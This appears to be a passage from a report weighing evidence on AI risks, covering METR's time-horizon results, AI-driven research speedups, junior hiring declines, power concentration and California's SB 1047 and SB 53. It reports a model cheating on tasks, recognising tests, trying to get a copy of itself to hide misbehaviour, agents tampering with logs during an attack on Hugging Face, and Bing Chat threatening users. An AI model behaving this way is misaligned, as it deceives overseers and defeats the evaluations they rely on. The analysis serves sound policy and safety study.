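Suppose an agent attempts a task six times. It succeeds twice without cheating, fails twice without cheating and tries to cheat twice. Its success rate is 33% if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 50% if it leaves them out and 67% if it counts them as successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

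An employer who wants working software needs the lowest of the three figures, because a program that passes the tests only by cheating is useless. Someone worried about a break-in should pay more attention to the attempts at cheating, since much of hacking is finding unintended ways to reach a goal. But 270 hours is not an estimate of hacking ability, because it depends on flaws in METR's own tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

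The time horizons of better-behaved models are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Including the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

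Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For AI, 30-minute tasks were scarcely harder than two-minute ones, but difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

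### Models that notice the test

A test of propensity is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. OpenAI also told METR about cases where the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

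Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a new model would break rules when it expected to get away with it, and that a well-behaved model passes a test 95% of the time. If a badly behaved model can't recognise the test and passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the new model is badly behaved from 10% to about 2%. If a badly behaved model usually recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.5%. A failure raises the chance in both cases. Test awareness therefore mainly weakens the evidence that a company would use to show that its model is safe.

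Some safety tests mostly measure general ability. For *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave many language models ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, combined the results into one capability score, and checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Several popular benchmarks correlated closely, including tests of truthfulness and ethical understanding, so a developer could improve its scores on them by training a more capable model. On tests of dangerous knowledge, safety scores fell as capability rose, because more capable models know more about weapons.

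METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that more capable models don't automatically behave better. The model was one of the more capable of its time, yet it had the highest cheating rate METR had detected. A model can correctly identify an action as against the rules in an ethics test and still be no less likely to take it when it has a task to finish.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

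Developers also track how much AI speeds up AI research, and almost all the evidence on this comes from the developers themselves. The speedup matters for loss of control because faster progress leaves less time to find problems like those of July before the next model arrives.

OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. In one breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run and serve models.

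These figures are well below what METR's graph might lead people to expect. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents complete 80% of real tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasters using benchmarks project horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for vague or impossible tasks, and he used projections where METR has no measurement. He puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks at four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure.

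The most independent study so far is METR's investigation at Anthropic, where four researchers spent 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the increase to AI. But the scores come from Anthropic's own capability index, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, though METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the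 redacted evidence.

Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which is much more than 1.9. Both figures could be right. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With s = 12 and f = 0.55, this comes to 2.0. The other 45% might be waiting for experiments to finish. But METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. A regulator who relied on the staff survey would be far more alarmed than one who relied on the index.

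METR's work with OpenAI has similar limits. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI a right to review the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The case for using the tests anyway

The capability tests were accurate about what they measured. AISI's results came out in April, about three months before the attack on Hugging Face, and gave reason to ask whether a test environment could hold a model that could take over a simulated company network. The results could have justified stronger containment, even though they did not predict the attack. OpenAI could have built that containment without knowing whether its models would try to get out.

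The trend in time horizons is also more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally cancels out of the growth rate. He could not rule out a bias from METR assigning stronger people to the harder tasks. A government that wants to know whether it has one year or five to prepare can learn more from the growth rate than from the latest horizon.

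Naam's criticism also applies less to hacking than to office work or research. His figures describe messy tasks with no exact definition of success. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked and can try again if it hasn't, much as in METR's tasks. The agents that kept up an operation for days in July came from a company whose agents, by Naam's estimate, could manage only 16 minutes of ordinary work with 80% reliability. For cyberattacks, benchmark scores may be a better guide than the companies' records of everyday use.

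Low scores on capability tests used to be reasonable evidence of safety, as they were in biology, but the leading models no longer get low scores. Another capability test would therefore be less useful to a funder than a good test of whether agents stay within their instructions, or of whether a closed environment can contain a thousand of them at once. Some of the missing evidence would take little extra work to produce, since METR already has to identify cheating to calculate a time horizon and could publish the cheating rate for every model it tests.

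## Slow harms: jobs and the concentration of power

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by AI agents within days of the attack. Other harms, such as lost jobs, may take years to show, and people use more and more AI in the meantime.

### What a lag costs

Suppose a harm appears L years after its cause, and use of the AI system behind it doubles every d years. By the time anyone first sees the harm, use has grown by a factor of

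2^(L/d)

With a three-year lag and yearly doubling, that is 2³, so use is eight times as high as when the harm began.

| Lag | Use doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 years | 64 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 5 years | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

The same number gives an estimate of how much harm is still to come. If every harm takes exactly three years to appear, the harm visible today comes from use at least three years old, which is only an eighth of all use so far. The other seven-eighths of the harm has yet to appear, and stopping all use today would not prevent it. Tobacco and fossil fuels are the usual historical comparisons.

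The formula makes some strong assumptions:

- Use keeps doubling at the same rate. If 20% of workers use a tool, three more doublings would bring the figure to an impossible 160%, although each worker could still use it more.
- Each use stays equally harmful. In the chatbot estimates for 2025, harm per conversation fell by almost half.
- Every case has the same lag. In practice the fastest cases appear first, so people may notice the harm before the typical lag has passed.
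- Nobody changes course before the harm appears.

The lag also depends on what people measure. Bengio and colleagues report that four months after ChatGPT came out, writing jobs on one online labour platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Clients can stop hiring freelancers within weeks, but an employer that needs fewer staff may hire fewer new people instead, which can take years to make much difference to total employment.

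### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks the monthly payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees, using data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, which labour economists use to mean how far a language model could do an occupation's tasks.

From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

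Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because of layoffs, since young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the AI explanation is flawed. One alternative explanation is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. To test this and other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, adjusting for other differences between them.

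| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. Neither of the last two figures is statistically significant by the usual cut-off. It isn't clear whether adjusting for education is right. It removes a distortion if the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared, but it removes part of AI's own effect if AI is good at exactly the things colleges teach.

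The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. By mid-2020, employment of young people in them had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations, and it has since fallen by about 30. The end of the boom accounts for 13 of those 30 points. The other 17 took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level, so a return to normal can't explain the whole fall.

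The 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole, because ADP's records over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in ADP's records but only 2.2 in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources have similar figures for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly on education, health and public administration.

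Other official records do show the same pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper (Tucker, 2026), found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. In France, permanent-contract hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed (Bertheau, 2026, *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?* [roughly, "After ChatGPT, fewer hires of juniors"]).

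Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. This timing is slight evidence against AI as the cause, because few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within a few months. However, some may have held back on hiring because they expected to reorganise later.

### The rival explanation from remote work

Many of the jobs that AI can do are also jobs that people can do from home. Managers may be less willing to hire beginners who will seldom sit near anyone able to train them. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In separate estimates, a large increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they estimated the two effects together, the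 effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

The reason for including both is that

apparent effect of AI = true effect of AI + r × true effect of remote work

where r is the average increase in remote-work exposure that goes with one unit of AI exposure. Suppose r is 0.8 and remote work lowers the junior share by five points. AI would then appear to lower it by four points even if it did nothing.

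The timing also supports Lambert and Schindler. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Something other than ChatGPT must have started the decline, although AI could still have prolonged it.

But the joint calculation can also understate the effect of AI. Ratings of AI exposure are rough judgements about tasks, whereas job advertisements often state whether people can work from home. When researchers measure one of two related causes less precisely, part of its effect tends to show up in the estimate for the other. The two causes may also work together. Forked Lightning's newsletter suggests that remote work made routine office tasks easier to automate by putting them in a form a machine could read.

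Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation as closely as they could with ADP's records and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and defined juniors by role instead of age. The remote-work explanation is harder to apply to jobs that are difficult to do from home. Among these jobs, too, employment of young people has grown more slowly where AI exposure is higher, and some of them, such as bank teller and receptionist, are fairly exposed.

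Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead. They used the US government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates in the summer of 2026 with recent graduates in earlier summers, with older graduates, and with young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in unemployment, even after counting people who said they wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. They found some sign that unemployment was related to remote work.

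This result is compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed. The survey also includes few recent graduates in any one month, so a moderate rise could go undetected.

Young workers without a degree may be more affected than graduates. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025, since updated with data to 2026) found that the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. The number of young workers without a degree fell by about 15%.

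### Copilot and the contract dates

The best evidence that AI itself reduces hiring comes from Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (November 2026), which studied GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational firms that together employ 38% of American programmers.

Simply comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't would not have worked, because the buyers were already hiring more people before it was available. Comparing programmers with other workers would not have worked either, because demand for programmers was falling anyway. At firms that never adopted Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

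Raymond and Dillon used contract dates instead. All the firms already stored their code with GitHub and reviewed their GitHub contracts on a fixed schedule. When GitHub began selling Copilot to large firms in January 2023, a firm with a review coming up could easily add it. A firm whose review was a year away would have had to bring together its lawyers, security staff and buyers just for Copilot. GitHub and its customers had set these schedules before Copilot existed, so the dates should be unrelated to a firm's hiring plans or how many of its staff worked from home.

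A year after their reviews, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Most firms would have made the same choice whatever their review date, so the effect on those that adopted because of the date must be larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate it at 29%, or about 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55. (Dividing 7.6% by 0.20 would give 38%; the published 29% refers to quarterly hiring.)

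The timing of reviews had no effect on hiring before Copilot's launch, or on hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff after it. Hires of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hires of experienced ones did not fall.

The average firm in the sample had 8,000 employees, so 16 fewer hires a quarter is about 0.2% of its workforce, and an economist watching total employment would have missed the drop. Junior hiring is therefore a much better leading indicator than total employment.

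The study also shows how long it takes to establish a cause. Hiring slowed within a year of the contract reviews, but the paper appeared three years and ten months after Copilot's launch. If use doubled every year, it would double in the first period and grow about 14-fold in the second. A government that waits for proof of causation has to plan for the longer delay.

The result covers one product, one profession and large firms, and the data end in June 2025. Junior workers these firms didn't hire may have found jobs at smaller ones. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though it isn't obvious which result the company would have preferred. Raymond and Dillon estimate that other economic pressures on technical occupations explain at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022. If the same held for other exposed jobs, which nobody has shown, AI would account for at most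 about half of the 19% gap.

Researchers could largely settle the question by repeating this design for newer tools and other occupations, such as customer service. AI companies would have to share records of which firms bought what and when. Linking those records to payrolls for the whole economy would show whether the junior workers missing from these firms found jobs elsewhere. Researchers can't link them to ADP's data, because the firms in it are anonymous. Hiring trends could also help show whether remote work or AI is the main cause. If junior hiring recovers as firms call staff back to the office, even though AI use keeps growing, the cause was probably remote work. If the gap keeps widening in jobs that can't be done from home, AI is the more likely cause.

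### Measuring the concentration of power

Concentration of power, which the Delphi panel placed among its five most severe risks, doesn't even have an agreed measure comparable to the employment figures. Several indicators are available, but each would miss something important.

| Indicator | What a rise would suggest | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest companies' share of computing power | Few others can train the most capable models | Who controls rented computers, and new methods that need less computing |
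| Largest companies' share of AI revenue | Customers have few alternatives | The influence of free products, and of companies that lose money |
| Share of people or firms without access to the best models | A few groups have abilities that others lack | Models that companies use only internally |
| Governments' dependence on a few suppliers | Officials would find it hard to refuse a supplier's demands | The power of a government over its suppliers, and dependence through subcontractors |

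Market shares also depend on which part of the industry an analyst looks at. Competition authorities often add up the squares of the companies' shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose ten AI companies each have 10% of the market. H is then 0.10, the lowest possible value for ten companies. If eight of them rent their computers from the same cloud provider and the other two own theirs, the shares of computing are 80%, 10% and 10%, and H is 0.66. The industry looks competitive when H is calculated from market shares, but the shares of computing suggest that the cloud provider could shut down most of it.

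Comparing companies with countries is more dramatic but less useful. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, note that Alphabet's yearly revenue of $183 billion would have ranked 54th among countries by GDP. But revenue is not comparable with GDP, because GDP excludes the cost of what a business buys from others. Alphabet also lacks a government's powers to tax and arrest people.

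Their account of a dispute in Australia is more informative about power. In 2021 the government proposed to make Google and Facebook pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the two sides reached an agreement. An analyst could count such confrontations and record who gave way. But the count would leave out laws that governments never proposed because they expected a fight, and a very powerful company might seldom need to fight.

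Market measures also leave out governments' power over their own citizens. If ten equally sized firms compete to sell facial recognition to the police, H is only 0.10, but the police can watch far more people than before. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research that found AI surveillance in every major region of the world, in democracies as well as autocracies. Companies and governments sometimes gain power together. For example, more than 2,000 American police departments had partnerships with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business.

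Combining these indicators into one index would require weights, and people who disagree about whether companies or governments are the greater danger would choose different ones. It may be more useful to measure dependence directly. For example, a ministry could run an exercise to find out how long it would take to replace its main AI supplier. Three years would be worrying regardless of market shares.

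### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the effects of existing AI can make an existential catastrophe more likely. They borrow the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it for anything that raises the probability of such a catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond. A war between great powers might not end civilisation, for example, but it could lead countries to build or use weapons that would.

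They describe how recommendation systems that spread false information could weaken public trust and, as a result, the response to a pandemic, and how an arms race between countries could lead developers to skip safety work. They also describe how AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which Ord would count as an existential catastrophe in itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century is 1% if people trust public health advice and 3% if they don't. If the chance that trust collapses is 20%, the overall risk is

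0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%

If AI raises the chance of a collapse to 50%, the overall risk rises to 2.0%, even though no AI system has helped anyone make a virus. To do this calculation with real numbers, researchers would need to know how much AI affects trust and how much trust affects deaths. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen estimate neither, and they deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, such as help in responding to a pandemic. They make a good case that these routes exist, but they can't show whether AI has raised the total risk.

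In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe comes from a single overwhelming event, such as a highly capable AI system taking over the world. An accumulative one comes from many smaller harms, including manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption, which interact and weaken society until a shock it could otherwise have managed causes it to collapse. The corroded lid at Davis-Besse was dangerous in a similar way, because the emergency cooling was also faulty.

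Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs no shock at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI will become able to do most of this work, and competition will push companies and countries to use it.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose their influence over them. Voting rights may not be enough, because whoever controls the AI can also shape laws and public opinion.
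4. Losses in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another, so that people may be unable to regain control by the time they agree that they should.

This could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial test of the first premise, since their rulers depend less on taxing their citizens. Many of these countries are autocracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive when a government depends less on its people. AI would be a harder test, because it could also replace the soldiers and officials that even an oil state needs.

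### Objections and replies

Societies have adapted to new technology many times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the spread of computers eventually led to strong growth in employment and real wages. A defender of the disempowerment argument would answer that earlier machines left people with other work that only people could do, whereas AI may learn the new work as well. That answer depends on a forecast, and the evidence so far does not come close to establishing the argument's second premise. It shows fewer openings for juniors in some occupations and growing employment overall.

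Trends also reverse. Exposed occupations gained 13 points in the pandemic and then lost them, and dominant companies are sometimes overtaken. The usual reply is that reversals often depend on people with some leverage, such as workers who can strike or voters who can remove a government, and that this trend would weaken those people. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that people lose their leverage before they notice what is happening, whereas the Australian government noticed while it still had enough leverage to get an agreement.

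A third objection is that the argument is hard to refute. If nothing terrible has happened by 2040, its defenders can say that the process is still under way. Claims about sudden catastrophes are similarly hard to refute, as the calculation for four years without an AI-assisted attack showed. Defenders can meet the objection by making each premise testable. If AI did a growing share of all work for ten years, while workers' share of national income stayed the same and governments went on enforcing laws against AI companies, the first and third premises would look much weaker. Defenders would have to say in advance which changes would count against them, because otherwise they could explain away any result.

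If even part of the argument is right, governments and funders can't divide AI problems neatly into present harms and catastrophic risks. The decline in junior hiring hurts people now and is also early evidence about whether employers will keep needing workers. A funder with one budget for each category could easily leave it out of both, because it looks too mundane for the catastrophe budget and too uncertain for the present-harms budget.

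Not every present harm adds to catastrophic risk. Biased hiring software is unfair whether or not it affects the risk of human extinction, and it is hard to see how hiring bias with an impact ratio of 0.75 would lead to the loss of human control. Anyone who claims that a present harm adds to catastrophic risk should be able to name the links between them and suggest how to measure at least one. For jobs, they could start with the kind of records that Raymond and Dillon obtained from GitHub, which other AI companies presumably keep too.

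## How much evidence lawmakers ask for

Raymond and Dillon's evidence that GitHub Copilot reduced hiring appeared almost four years after the product's launch. Legislators can seldom wait that long, and they could wait indefinitely for evidence of the same quality about a catastrophe that has never happened. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, partly because he thought it lacked a sound basis in evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which covers much the same risks but imposes lighter duties.

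### The veto of SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, as well as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks and crimes. It also covered other harms of similar severity. Before training a model, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down quickly. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

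Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, objected that the bill prioritised hypothetical risks over demonstrable ones such as discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. In a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models and that developers had no standardised tests to confirm whether a model could cause critical harm. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that eight of the state's Democrats in Congress sent similar objections to Newsom. A coalition went further in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), calling the harms "entirely theoretical".

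Researchers could address the complaint about missing tests, but only a disaster, or something close to one, could answer the complaint that no mass-casualty harm had occurred.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and on an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. That standard allows forecasts and laboratory tests as evidence. Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

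Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These objections are hard to reconcile with his decision a year later to sign SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and doesn't consider the setting either.

### What changed in a year

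After the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for an expert report. In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues responded with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They argued that evidence includes simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, as well as records of harm. As they put it, nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict extensive damage. The analogy to AI is imperfect, because physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, and nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems might escape control.

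They also listed what had changed since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with precautionary safeguards. There was also more evidence that models could deceive their developers and recognise when they were being tested. All this evidence came from tests and the companies' own judgement, so it gave someone who wanted to see actual casualties no more reason to support a law. But Newsom had asked about the direction of AI capabilities, and the evidence on that was much stronger than before.

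Bommasani and colleagues did not back a particular bill, but the legislature cited their work in SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of SB 53. The table compares the two, using the text of SB 53 in AGORA and the law firm Pillsbury's summary of SB 1047's penalties.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
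|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No general ban, but the developer must publish a report on the model |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required, but the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
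| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model at SB 1047's minimum training cost of $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53's heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so its maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue.

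SB 53 in effect lets each large developer set its own standard of evidence. The developer must publish a framework and follow it, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But it chooses its own capability thresholds, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies also have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because vague ones are harder to violate.

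SB 53 and SB 1047 also define reportable incidents differently. Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face and the damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI probably had to report it under SB 53 only if its agents had deceived the company to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs might qualify, but this is arguable. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence, but it would probably have produced more reports of precursors than SB 53, which he signed.

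We can't tell from California alone whether stronger evidence or lighter duties made the difference, because both changed at once. The lighter duties were easier for companies to accept. As the legislature noted in SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

### Marginal risk

In 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote in a statement hosted by Stanford RegLab that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks, because significant legislation passed without it might do more harm than good. The group included Arvind Narayanan, who considers extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy.

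In July 2025 the same 17 people and three others published a fuller version of their position. They still wanted policy to be based on credible evidence, but they put much more emphasis on using policy to produce it. They recommended incentives for testing models before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for independent researchers. They also suggested "if-then" plans, in which people who disagree about how likely a danger is agree in advance how to respond if certain evidence appears. SB 53 requires developers to describe plans of this kind, but the legislature did not commit to one of its own.

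They also wanted lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds to existing tools such as search engines:

marginal risk = risk with AI − risk with existing tools

This test is sensible because restricting a chatbot would achieve little if a terrorist could find the same instructions in a library. Both California bills included a version of it by excluding harm from information that people could readily get elsewhere.

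The answer depends on what counts as an existing tool. Suppose each of five successive AI models makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. Each increase is small, but the fifth model makes success 61% more likely than it was before any of them existed (1.1⁵ = 1.61). SB 53 partly avoids this problem because it counts information as already available only if people can get it from something other than a general-purpose AI model. Under SB 1047, a small AI model outside the bill's scope could apparently have counted as another source.

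Measuring marginal risk can also require a large experiment. Active Site's biology trial made the right comparison, between novices with and without AI, but it was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success would need roughly 600 to 800 people instead of 153, depending on the statistical test. At the same cost per person, the total would be about $8 million to $10 million. A government could easily afford that, but the trial would still cover only one step towards an attack.

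Discrimination rules would be hard to justify by the same test. To show that hiring software adds to discrimination, a researcher has to compare it with the recruiters who would otherwise make the decisions, and New York City's audits do not include that comparison. Few people would accept this gap as a reason to permit biased software, because unlawful discrimination is unlawful even if recruiters discriminate more. But a lawmaker who demands proof of marginal risk for biological weapons and not for hiring should be able to explain why the standards differ.

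### Is the evidence itself biased?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable, but object to setting the standard of evidence so high that governments can't require the disclosures that would produce more of it. They also argue that the existing evidence covers a biased sample of the risks.

Companies choose what to publish about their AI incidents. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind them. OpenAI was more open about the attack on Hugging Face, though it limited what outside investigators could examine.

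Even among present harms, some are easier to study than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make hostile statements about a group, but researchers still find subtler bias in the words and ideas that such models associate with different people. Studies of fairness concentrate on race and gender, as public debate in Western countries does, and may miss discrimination by caste or religion in India. A government that relied on the published evidence could therefore neglect some forms of discrimination as well as the risk of an engineered pandemic.

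Past success can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Nine safe flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight, by the same calculation used earlier for years without an AI-assisted attack.

Casper and colleagues add that AI companies fund or employ many of the researchers who produce the evidence. They criticise the 2024 statement for not disclosing that five of its 17 signatories, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties. The website later added a note that several signatories had unlisted affiliations, and the version published in July 2025 listed individual ties. Readers should have known about these ties from the start, though a financial interest doesn't refute an argument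 for strong evidence.

These are mostly reasons to think the evidence understates the risks, but other biases work in the opposite direction. Surveys such as the Delphi study may attract people who are already worried, and a company may benefit if customers believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. So a legislator can't work out how far to adjust her estimate of a particular risk just from knowing that the evidence is biased.

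### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet

Casper and colleagues compare the calls for evidence with campaigns by tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations, one from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from Lofgren and her colleagues in 2024, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The quotations sound alike, but requests for more evidence sound much the same whether or not the evidence already exists.

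Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and the first federal warning label appeared in 1966. Tobacco companies had confirmed the danger in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Anyone who wanted evidence of harm in 1965 could have looked at the death rates, but no such figures exist for AI-assisted pandemics or loss of control.

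Fossil fuels are a closer match, because most of the damage still lay in the future. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. It treated a 25% increase in carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic. The actual increase from 1968 was about 14%, according to measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, so the report correctly forecast a rise but overestimated its size. Exxon's later projections of global warming were 63–83% accurate, according to Bommasani and colleagues, but the company publicly called such projections speculative.

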